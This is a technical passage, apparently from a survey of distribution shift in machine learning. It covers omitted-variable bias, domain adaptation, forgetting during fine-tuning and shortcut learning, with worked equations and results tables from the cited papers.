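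The models showed little sign of uncertainty. DeepSeek answered each question ten more times, and for 93 of its 229 initial errors it gave the same wrong answer every time. On common words with new meanings, disagreement among those answers separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 56%. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 46%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The 2013 detector did better on its own task, but it could compare a whole collection of new text with the old, which a model given only one clause can't do.

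Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 69.9% to 96.6%. Asking it to explain the term first from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 70.8%, because this corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The gain from definitions was smaller in real contracts, where they raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 answers and making 83 correct ones wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

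Courts sometimes need to know what an ordinary reader would take a word in a law to mean, and some American judges have consulted language models to find out. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers agreed at best moderately with those of people asked similar questions, so the meaning a model treats as usual is not always the public's.

### Medical shorthand

In medicine, the closest tests concern abbreviations. "CA" can mean cancer or California, and both meanings appear in the web pages used to train models. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether models could expand 59 ambiguous abbreviations in excerpts from clinical notes. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, got 76% right. The excerpts sometimes revealed the answer, so the researchers wrote a second test with less context, on 100 items of clinical shorthand.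 Llama got 83% of those right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, got 96%.

Accuracy was higher for terms that the training text used more often in their clinical meaning. How often a term appears there with that meaning can differ greatly from how often hospitals use it. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurred 10,766 times in one collection of hospital notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte training collection, used it with that meaning.

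Training on more medical text can teach a model the medical meanings of familiar words, but it can also lead the model to see technical meanings in everyday words. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a model with further training on medical text, labelled "elevated" and "consumption" as jargon when identifying jargon in patient records, while a general-purpose model correctly treated them as everyday English. The paper attributes these errors to the training examples, most of which paired a clinical setting with a genuine technical term, so the model learned to treat the setting alone as evidence of jargon.

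## Known features with the wrong weights

A familiar feature may need a different weight in a new domain because its meaning has changed, because the outputs occur with different frequencies, or because an unrecorded variable is no longer correlated with it. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

### Changed relations and changed frequencies

The relation between features and output can change while the inputs and outputs, taken separately, look the same as before. *Explanation Shift* (2022) constructs such a case. In the source domain the output is

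y = a + α·x₁ + β·x₂ + noise

and in the target domain α and β change places. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same distribution, the outputs also have the same distribution in both domains. A developer who compares only the spread of the inputs and the spread of the outputs will find no difference. But if α is 3, β is 1 and each input has a variance of 1, the source model's predictions are off by 2(x₁ − x₂), which adds 8 to the average squared error.

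A change in how often each output occurs is easier to repair. In the earlier flu example, suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. A fever then multiplies the odds of flu by eight in any month. If 20% of all patients have flu in January, a fever raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1. If 1% have it in July, a fever raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99. So two out of three patients with a fever have flu in January, but only about one in 13 do in July.

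On a logarithmic scale, the fever adds the same amount in both months and only the starting point differs. A linear classifier whose probabilities were right in January can therefore be adjusted for July by changing a single constant and keeping all the symptom weights. If it has no constant, training builds the January frequencies into the symptom weights, which are then wrong in July. The method in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in the inputs, the outputs and the relation between them, which can help a developer judge whether a new constant is enough.

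### A variable nobody recorded

Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ in every domain, but the data contain only x₁. Let both variables have an average of zero and a variance of 1. The weight for x₁ that gives the smallest squared error is

w = cov(x₁, y) / var(x₁) = cov(x₁, x₁ + x₂) = 1 + cov(x₁, x₂)

The 1 is x₁'s own contribution. The covariance is the part of x₂'s contribution that the weight on x₁ also captures because the two vary together. If the covariance is 0.8 in the source domain and −0.5 in the target domain, training on the source produces a weight of 1.8, while the best weight for the target is 0.5.

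To see what the old weight costs, let w* be the best weight in the target domain. What remains of y after subtracting w*·x₁ has no covariance with x₁, so the squared error of any other weight w splits into two parts:

E[(y − w·x₁)²] = E[(y − w*·x₁)²] + (w − w*)²

Keeping the source weight of 1.8 in the target domain, where 0.5 is best, adds 1.3² = 1.69 to the error. The lowest possible error in the target is 0.75, so the total is 2.44. This is worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. In the source domain, the model's error was only 0.36, and there was no sign of the problem.

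Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. More source data would only make the estimate of 1.8 more precise. Reweighting the training examples doesn't help either, because x₁ can have exactly the same distribution in both domains, and then every ratio p_T(x₁)/p_S(x₁) is 1. Recording x₂ solves the problem, because the best weight on each feature is then 1 in both domains.

Namkoong's lecture slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, give an example from US census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education did worse in Maryland. Namkoong attributes the changed relation between the model's inputs and employment to the missing variable, since education affects whether people have jobs.

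### Omitted variables in text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that models of text leave out some variables. Some of these lie outside the text, such as facts about the person who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, where a human reader could find them, but are lost when a model turns the text into a list of numbers.

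They consider a developer who has labelled texts from the source domain and only unlabelled ones from the target, and who wants to know how well a model will do on the target. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a text, which measures how wrong its output is, and let h be the list of numbers that represents the text. A standard estimate uses the ratio α(h) = p_T(h)/p_S(h), familiar from the correction for covariate shift, together with a second model g(h) that predicts the loss:

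estimated target loss = average of g(h) over target texts + average of α(h)·(ℓ − g(h)) over source texts

The average over the target texts is a forecast. The average over the source texts, where the answers are known, corrects this forecast for g's errors and gives more weight to texts that resemble the target. If h held all the relevant information, the estimate would be right as long as either α or g was right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. But α and g both depend only on h, so a variable that h omits can bias both.

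Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal statistics to limit how far off the estimate can be:

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

- σ is the typical error of g on source texts.
- ν measures how different the domains look in terms of h. It is 1 if they look identical and grows as they diverge.
- C_Y measures how much of g's remaining error the omitted variables would explain.
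- C_D measures how much more different the domains would look if h included the omitted variables.
- ρ measures how closely the effects behind C_Y and C_D go together.

The developer can compute σ and ν from the data. The other three depend on variables that nobody has, so the developer must assume values for them. The developer can find plausible values by hiding some known features from the model and calculating how strong they would have been as omitted variables. Because the bound is a product, it is zero if the missing variable has no effect on the loss, or if it is equally common in both domains among texts with the same h. Adding the bound to the estimate gives a worst case.

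Lin and colleagues applied this to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on school competition mathematics. The source was MATH, a set of problems they expected to be in the model's training data. The targets were two sets of altered problems, a simple set that changes surface details such as the numbers and a hard set that changes the logic. The standard estimate overstated the model's performance on both sets, and more so on the hard one. They then increased the product ρ·C_Y·C_D until the worst case matched the model's true performance, and took the resulting product as the strength of the omitted variables.

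It was much larger for the hard problems, whichever representation of the text they used for α and g. GPT-4.1's own representation had the smallest upper limit. Most of the weaker representations gave a ν close to 1, so by their measure the hard problems were almost indistinguishable from the originals. One possible missing variable is whether the model had already seen a problem in training, which can't be determined from the problem's wording. The researchers fitted the strength to results they already had, so the experiment measures how much was missing but does not test whether a developer could have predicted the loss.

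They also trained models to minimise the worst case instead of the standard estimate. For one test, they calculated an artificial label from ten features of Amazon reviews and hid a random selection of them. They trained the models on reviews of musical instruments and tested them on reviews of office products. Over 100 repetitions, the advantage of worst-case training grew with the importance of the hidden features.

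With real labels, the best degree of pessimism varied a lot. EmoBank is a collection of sentences that readers rated from negative to positive. Lin and colleagues used sentences with a positive intention as the source and those with a negative intention as the target, so the writer's intention was the missing variable. The gain was largest at a pessimism strength of 0.8. For hate speech, with comments from Reddit as the source and from the website Gab as the target, the gain was largest at 0.06, and more pessimism than that made the models worse. They infer that much of the shift in EmoBank is unobservable, but little of the shift between Reddit and Gab is. However, finding the best strengths required target labels, and the models they trained were linear and used word-list features. It is not yet known whether worst-case training would help a large language model.

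### How often weights change

A single set of weights can work nearly as well in two domains as separate weights for each, even though missing variables can change any weight. Blitzer and colleagues found this when they tested the assumption behind their coupled method, that one set of weights suits both domains. In predicting star ratings of books, a model trained on reviews of both books and kitchen appliances had a squared error of 1.38, compared with 1.35 for one trained on books alone. For part-of-speech tagging in the Wall Street Journal, a tagger trained jointly with biomedical text made 4.2% errors, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the Journal alone.

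Blitzer and colleagues describe the differences in error between the joint and separate models as relatively minor. That is fair for the reviews, where the joint model's error was about 2% higher, but the joint tagger made about 14% more errors than the separate one. The reviews have around 100,000 features, counting single words and pairs of words. A joint model can give "predictable" a weight somewhere between the two it needs and make up the difference with words that occur mostly in one domain. Blitzer and colleagues concede that their assumption, that a good joint model exists, is often too strong when there are few features. Even if one exists, training on books alone might not find it.

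Tables of data about people usually have few features. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on US census data and traffic records from one place or year and tested them on another. For the 169 pairs of training and test data in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) to split the fall into a part caused by different inputs and a part caused by a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. According to the paper's introduction, a changed relation was the main cause of 80% of these falls. According to a later passage, it caused more than half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs. The table shows some of their examples, including two in which different inputs caused most of the fall.

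| Data | Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from a changed relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Income in California | mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0 |

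The last pair is artificial. The researchers sampled it to get a strong change in inputs, because such changes were prominent among the natural pairs only over time. They also selected the 169 pairs for their large falls, so the percentages show what usually causes a large fall in such data, not how often the relation changes between two places picked at random.

When the relation between features and labels changes, it is also harder to choose a model. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and compared each model's accuracy in the source domain with its accuracy in the target domain. Between younger and older Californians, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy, so the best model for one group was usually good for the other. Between California and Puerto Rico, it explained only 19%.

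### Why reviews and census records differ

Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing variables explain the difference. People label a photograph or a review by looking at it, so nearly everything that determines the label is in the input. A person's income, however, depends on the local economy and many other factors that the census table omits.

Their own case study supports this. The income model predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000 with 81.7% accuracy, but its accuracy in Puerto Rico was only 71.4%. To find where the relation had changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each place and looked for groups for which the two models' predictions differed. They differed most for college-educated women over 30 with full-time jobs in fields such as management, law and education. Namkoong notes that language matters in these occupations, and the two places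 have different official languages. Adding a language variable from the census raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%.

In California, the same variable raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A developer who kept only the features that improved results there would probably have discarded it. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and it covers only two places.

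If missing variables are the reason, how the labels were produced matters more than whether the input is a text or a table. Predicting a company's share returns from its annual report is a text task, but it resembles predicting income from a census form because the returns depend on much that the report does not contain. EmoBank is an intermediate case, because readers judged the same sentences that the model received, but the writers' intentions still made a difference.

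Later work has mostly assumed that relations in census data change and looked for ways to adapt to this. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 pairs of places from three census datasets. It uses a language model to convert each table row into numbers and can add information about the place, which may stand in for some of the missing variables.

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) shows that extra training data can make predictions less accurate. The researchers trained models on Californian data to predict incomes in the other US states, then gradually added data from Puerto Rico. Their method avoided a large loss of accuracy by giving the Puerto Rican examples almost no influence. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (August 2026) still used income across the states as a stress test for estimating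 averages, because nobody can say in advance which kind of shift is involved.

### A shared weight and a weight for each domain

With some labels from both domains, a developer can observe the changes in weights directly. Daumé (2007), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, does this by making three copies of every feature: a general one, one for the source and one for the target. If x is the original list of features, the model receives

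source example: ⟨x, x, 0⟩  target example: ⟨x, 0, x⟩

and ordinary training does the rest. A feature with general weight g, source weight s and target weight t has a total weight of g + s in the source domain and g + t in the target. "The" can be evidence for a determiner through its general weight alone. "Monitor" can be evidence for a verb through its source weight and for a noun through its target weight.

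A penalty on large weights discourages the model from separating the domains without good reason. Suppose that the penalty is g² + s² + t², and that the data call for totals of w_S in the source and w_T in the target. The cheapest way to reach those totals is to set g = (w_S + w_T)/3, which makes the penalty

(w_S² + w_T² + (w_S − w_T)²) / 3

The penalty is 2/3 for total weights of 1 and 1, and 2 for total weights of 1 and −1. Opposite weights therefore carry three times the penalty of equal ones, and the model learns them only if they reduce its errors enough. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) applies the same division into shared and separate parts to neural networks.

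The table gives some of Daumé's results as percentages of wrong labels. In the phrase tasks, a program groups words into phrases. The Brown corpus is a mixed collection of American English.

| Task in the target domain | Source data only | Target data only | Both, one set of weights | Both, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
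| Names, telephone calls | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Phrases, telephone calls | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.51 |
| Phrases, Brown corpus section M | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

The biomedical row involves the same two domains as the joint-predictor test and changes how that test should be interpreted. A tagger trained on 950,000 words of the Wall Street Journal and 11,000 words of biomedical text did worse on biomedical text than one trained on the 11,000 words alone. Reducing the Journal's influence brought the error back to 4.15%, no better than with biomedical data alone. Two older methods did benefit from the Journal. Combining the predictions of a Journal tagger and a biomedical tagger lowered the error to 3.95%, and training on biomedical text with a penalty for departing from the Journal tagger's weights lowered it to 3.99%. Daumé's method did best, at 3.61%. Blitzer and colleagues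 had measured their joint tagger on the Journal, where labelled text was plentiful. A compromise between two domains can evidently seem harmless in the larger one and still increase the error in the smaller one.

The method failed on all eight sections of the Brown corpus when Daumé treated each as its own domain. In every section, a model trained only on source data beat one trained only on target data. He suggests the domains were too similar for separate weights to be worth learning. When he combined the eight sections into one domain, the method again had the lowest error. His rule of thumb is to use the method when a model trained only on target data beats one trained only on source data.

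Daumé also inspected the weights of a system that recognises names in six kinds of text. An initial capital was generally strong evidence for a name. Its additional weight was negative for Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, because many e-mail and web addresses fit the same pattern. The additional weight was zero for broadcast news, since those transcripts had no capitals. The lower-case word "bush" generally counted as evidence for a person, particularly on Usenet, where people wrote about the president without capitalising his name. The weights differed for telephone conversations because some speakers were talking about plants. These explanations came after the fact, but they show that a weight can change because of spelling habits or subject matter as well as meaning.

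A model can't learn target-specific weights without target labels, but the division into shared and domain-specific parts can still help to isolate what the domains have in common. In *Unsupervised Multi-Domain Adaptation with Feature Embeddings*, Yang and Eisenstein (2015) used unlabelled text to learn a shared list of numbers for each feature, plus a separate list for each period and genre. The separate lists capture local differences in how a word is used, such as what "plant" means to farmers and to factory managers. The tagger uses only the shared list.

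They trained taggers on Portuguese from 1800 to 1849 and tested them on older texts, some from as far back as the sixteenth century. The average accuracy was 87.5% without the learned features, 89.9% with one list per feature and 90.4% with the lists divided by period and genre. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from unlabelled text, and separating the periods and genres added only 0.5 percentage points.

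### Weights that move during adaptation

Developers often adapt a neural model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on data from the new domain. The model has only one set of weights, so fine-tuning also changes the weights it uses for the old domain. In *Domain adapted machine translation*, Saunders and DeNeefe examine what such a system loses. They trained a German-to-English system on 43.9 million general sentence pairs, fine-tuned copies of it on five narrower domains and tested the copies on news. For each copy, they counted the words in the human translations that the original system had produced correctly but the copy did not.

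| New domain | Loss of words that occur in the new data (%) | Loss of words absent from the new data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 7 | 37 |
| Koran | 17 | 60 |
| Law | 7 | 27 |
| Medicine | 9 | 47 |
| Subtitles | 9 | 11 |

The percentages count subword tokens. The researchers deliberately trained the system long enough to cause forgetting, so more cautious fine-tuning might do less damage. Some replacements were harmless, such as "risk" for "danger", but others changed the meaning. After fine-tuning on medical text, in which "billion" never occurred and "million" occurred 464 times, the system wrote "million" where it had correctly written "billion" before. After fine-tuning on the Koran, it replaced "week" with "month".

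The system often used the replacement word in ways that the new data did not. In the medical text, "match" occurred only as a verb in descriptions of experiments, but the system began to use it as a noun in place of "game". The software data contained "Donald" seven times, always for the computer scientist Donald Knuth or as part of a longer name, but the system began to write "Donald" for "Trump". Fine-tuning had apparently raised the scores of the new domain's words in all contexts, including those absent from the new data. The original word may still be available with a slightly lower score. If so, these are SCORE errors caused by the adaptation.

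Fine-tuning on more new data did not reliably protect general translation quality. Forgetting depended more on how much of the general vocabulary the new data covered. Saunders and DeNeefe reduced forgetting substantially by adding a fairly small number of general sentences, chosen to cover the missing words, to the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning can also damage the features themselves. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the pretrained features alone and trains only the last layer. Fine-tuning did better on data like the training data but could do worse when the domain changed a lot.

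An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose pretraining has produced a single feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ and b₂ both equal to 1, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The last layer multiplies h by a weight w, which starts at zero. In the labelled training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing raises w to 1, which makes the output correct for any input.

Fine-tuning changes w and b₁ together, and with small steps it stops when w is about 0.79 and b₁ about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in every training example. For a target input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore returns 0.79 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues show that the same mismatch arises in theory however small the training steps are, because fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like those in training more than the features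 of other inputs.

Their remedy is to train the last layer alone first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, w has already reached 1 when fine-tuning begins, so no error remains to push b₁ away from b₂. Pretrained features rarely fit a real task so exactly, so fine-tuning still has to adjust them, but it starts from a last layer that already uses them sensibly. In the experiments, this was more accurate than fine-tuning alone, both on data like the training data and in new domains.

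## Surface features that stop predicting the answer

The weight for "Christmas" made the invented book-review classifier slightly more accurate on books, and training keeps whatever raises accuracy on the training data. Researchers call reliance on such surface features shortcut learning.

The harm of relying on a surface feature stays hidden as long as the feature still accompanies the answer. Suppose 95% of the birds in a collection of photographs appear on the matching background, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of them right, and about as many in new photographs from the same collection. Its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, in a target domain where the backgrounds match only half the time, and to 5% where they match 5% of the time.

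Real classifiers usually use both the bird and the background, which makes their reliance on the background harder to notice. The two point to different labels in only 5% of the source photographs, so a classifier that gets all of those wrong loses five percentage points of accuracy.

### Why a model uses a feature it doesn't need

If the right features leave some doubt about the answer, a surface feature reduces errors in the source domain, so any model that minimises those errors will use it. But networks also rely on the background of an image when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens, using tasks designed to be easy, where one feature always determines the answer and is simple to learn. They found two reasons, which they call statistical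 skew and geometric skew.

Statistical skew comes from the number of examples on each side. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape feature always equals y. The background feature equals y in 90% of the training images (cows on grass, camels on sand) and −y in the other 10%. The classifier computes

score = w_shape · x_shape + w_back · x_back

and training reduces the average of e^(−y · score). Both weights start at zero, so every image has the same loss at first, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times its feature. That average is 1 for the shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the background. The background therefore gains weight almost as fast as the shape.

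Later steps correct this very slowly. With very small steps, the weights have an exact solution:

w_shape = ½ [ln(1 + 1.8t) + ln(1 + 0.2t)]

w_back = ½ [ln(1 + 1.8t) − ln(1 + 0.2t)]

where t is the number of steps times their size.

| Training time t | w_shape | w_back | w_back / w_shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
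| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never shrinks, but it matters less as the shape weight grows. That growth slows because the loss, and therefore each update, has become tiny. The last column also gives the value that the shape feature of a cow on sand must exceed for the model to classify it correctly. At t = 100, the model still classifies a half-hidden cow with a shape feature of 0.2 as a camel, but it classifies the cow correctly by t = 10,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and that it falls more slowly when the association in the training data is stronger.

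In one experiment with neural networks, every image had two copies, one with a surface feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. A second training set repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new images, so the two sets differed only in how often each copy appeared. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the surface feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

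Geometric skew would remain even with unlimited training time. Given long enough, a linear classifier of this kind approaches the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these smallest weights grow with the number of training images. They suspect that larger collections contain more odd cases, such as a cow seen from behind, which take large weights to classify by shape. Most of the odd cows stand on grass because most cows do. A modest weight on the background lets the classifier get these right without large shape weights, and the few cows on sand need only small ones. Together, these weights are smaller than those needed to classify every image by shape alone.

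Let r be the size of the shape weights that the exceptions alone require, divided by the size that all the images require. If the background feature is always 1 or −1, then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_back ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background of an image with a score of 1 then lowers the score by at least 1.6, to −0.6 or lower, and the image is misclassified. If r is 0.9, the background weight is at most 0.11, so a reversal has little effect.

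A surface feature can mislead a model even when simple counts show no association between that feature and the label. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues gave most of the training photographs of cats and dogs a blue tint and a few a green one, in the same proportions for both animals. Accuracy still fell by more than 20 points when every test photograph had the green tint. They traced the drop to a hidden association between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

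For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the two skews account for all of the reliance on surface features. Harder real tasks add other causes, such as a correct feature that is ambiguous or difficult to learn.

### Guessing the answer in language inference

In language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large collection of these pairs, paid workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three answers. The workers fell into habits such as writing that nobody is there, a quick way to contradict a caption, so words like "nobody" became evidence of contradiction.

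Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right answer for about 67% of the pairs in SNLI and 53% of those in MultiNLI, a later collection from more varied sources. Guessing would have got about a third right. A model could therefore get much of its score without doing the intended task of comparing the two sentences.

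Models also found a shortcut that uses both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS in which this rule often fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got 84% of MultiNLI right after training on it. On the HANS pairs where the overlap was misleading, it got fewer than one in five right, while guessing would have got half. Most of the failure disappeared when the researchers added similar pairs to the training data. Evidently BERT could learn to distinguish such pairs, but MultiNLI had contained too few exceptions to teach it to.

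Both tests have been public for years, so a high score from a current model could mean it has trained on them. Newly edited inputs are more informative. Chen and Besenk (2026) used such edits in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* to test classifiers with up to about half a billion parameters, and found that they still relied too much on names and formatting. Larger models usually receive the task as a written instruction, so the form of the instruction can become a surface feature too.

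### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Many sentences share the same pattern of parts of speech. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether language models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas. In their main illustration, a model correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

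To control what the models learned, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The pattern for a place and its country joined the two names with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They kept all the patterns this vague because wording such as "is located in" would have revealed the topic by itself.

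They trained OLMo-2 models, whose developers publish the training data, in three sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models then had to complete facts using five variants of each sentence:

- **Exact:** the wording from training.
- **Synonym:** similar words in the same pattern, such as "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- **Antonym:** opposite words in the same pattern.
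- **Disfluent:** random words in the same pattern, including "squeeze every purple happiness under".
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different pattern.

Each variant appeared once with the fact's own pattern and once with a pattern from another area, such as a sentence about a film's genre with a country's name in it. The table shows the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest models.

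| Variant | 1B, own pattern | 1B, other area's | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other area's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the sentence came from another area, even though the names and the correct answer were the same. Larger size helped mainly with paraphrases in the fact's own area.

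The models clearly learned to use the sentence to choose an answer. It is less clear whether they ignored its meaning, because the vague sentences have hardly any. One test sentence described a fundamental association linking Catalonia "with its corresponding", and the model had to complete it. The expected answer was "Spain", but the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "province". That answer fits its training, where the same pattern had appeared with facts about what kind of thing something is, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country. A careful human reader with the same training might have given the same answer.

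The antonym result is also weaker than it looks. For the country pattern, the opposite wording was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment means being connected, so the two reversals largely cancel, and a model that read the sentence closely could still answer with the country.

The largest model probably relied on a mixture of the part-of-speech sequence and familiar kinds of words, rather than on the sequence alone. The disfluent sentences keep the sequence exactly, yet the model scored only 0.13 on them in its own area.

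### Memorised facts and existing models

Memorised facts could explain some of these results, but not all of them. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France could answer "France" to almost any sentence containing "Paris", including a nonsense question, whatever the sentence pattern. The OLMo-2 models had presumably been trained on many of the Wikipedia facts before the experiment. Shaib and colleagues argue that memorised pairs would produce high scores with every variant and in every area. Instead, scores fell sharply with another area's sentence pattern and were low on disfluent sentences. High scores on antonyms in a fact's own area, taken alone, could come from either memory or sentence patterns.

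They also looked for the effect in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples with a fixed set of instruction wordings. In one task, Sentiment140, the model classifies a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, consists of language-inference pairs. The table gives accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the instructions.

| Model | Sentiment140, own area | Sentiment140, other area | E-SNLI, own area | E-SNLI, other area |
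|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Three of the four models scored lower on both tasks, but the way Shaib and colleagues defined the two areas would have caused some of the drop anyway. They could not see which wordings were in each model's training data, so they tried all of them. If the model answered an example correctly with a given wording, they counted that wording as part of the example's own area, and if it answered wrongly, they counted the wording as foreign. They left out examples that the model got right with every wording. A model that failed with the original wording will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure.

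Llama-4-Maverick's score did not fall on the Sentiment140 synonyms, but it was only 0.33, about what guessing among three answers would give. With antonyms, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Its Sentiment140 scores are all close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they were computed from very few prompts.

On E-SNLI, Llama's scores hardly changed between areas for any variant. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but it could also mean that the model was simply good at the task. It scored highest when the instruction kept its meaning (0.84 with synonyms and 0.72 with paraphrases) and lower with antonyms and random words, as expected if it was following the instructions. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain under any interpretation, because it scored about twice as high with antonyms (0.89) as with synonyms (0.44), even though antonyms make the instruction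 wrong.

OLMo-2-7B is the only tested model known to have had these two tasks in its training data, so Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They also tested no models that reason at length before answering. The controlled experiment shows that a model can learn to associate sentence form with subject area, but there is still little evidence that commercial models have learned such an association in ordinary training.

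### Missing or underweighted

A model that classifies birds by the background may have learned no useful features of the bird, or it may have learned them but given them too little weight. The second problem is easier to fix, because fitting new weights takes little compute, while learning new features requires retraining the whole network.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. As in the opening example, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, the smallest of which has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Models are usually judged by worst-group accuracy, which is their accuracy on the group they handle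 worst.

They first replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with backgrounds and 93.7% without. Another network, trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the bird, scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without. The latter score was almost the same as that of a network trained on images with no association between bird and background. Both networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had a stronger effect on their incorrect predictions.

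Their repair, last-layer retraining, follows from this:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced images.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the features below it fixed.
3. Take a small set of other labelled images with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer on those images, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

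They also tried it on three other tasks. In CelebA, the task is to identify the hair colour of celebrities in photographs. The surface feature is gender, and only 1% of the photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the surface feature is negation, one of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether online comments are toxic, and the surface feature is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

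| Task | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
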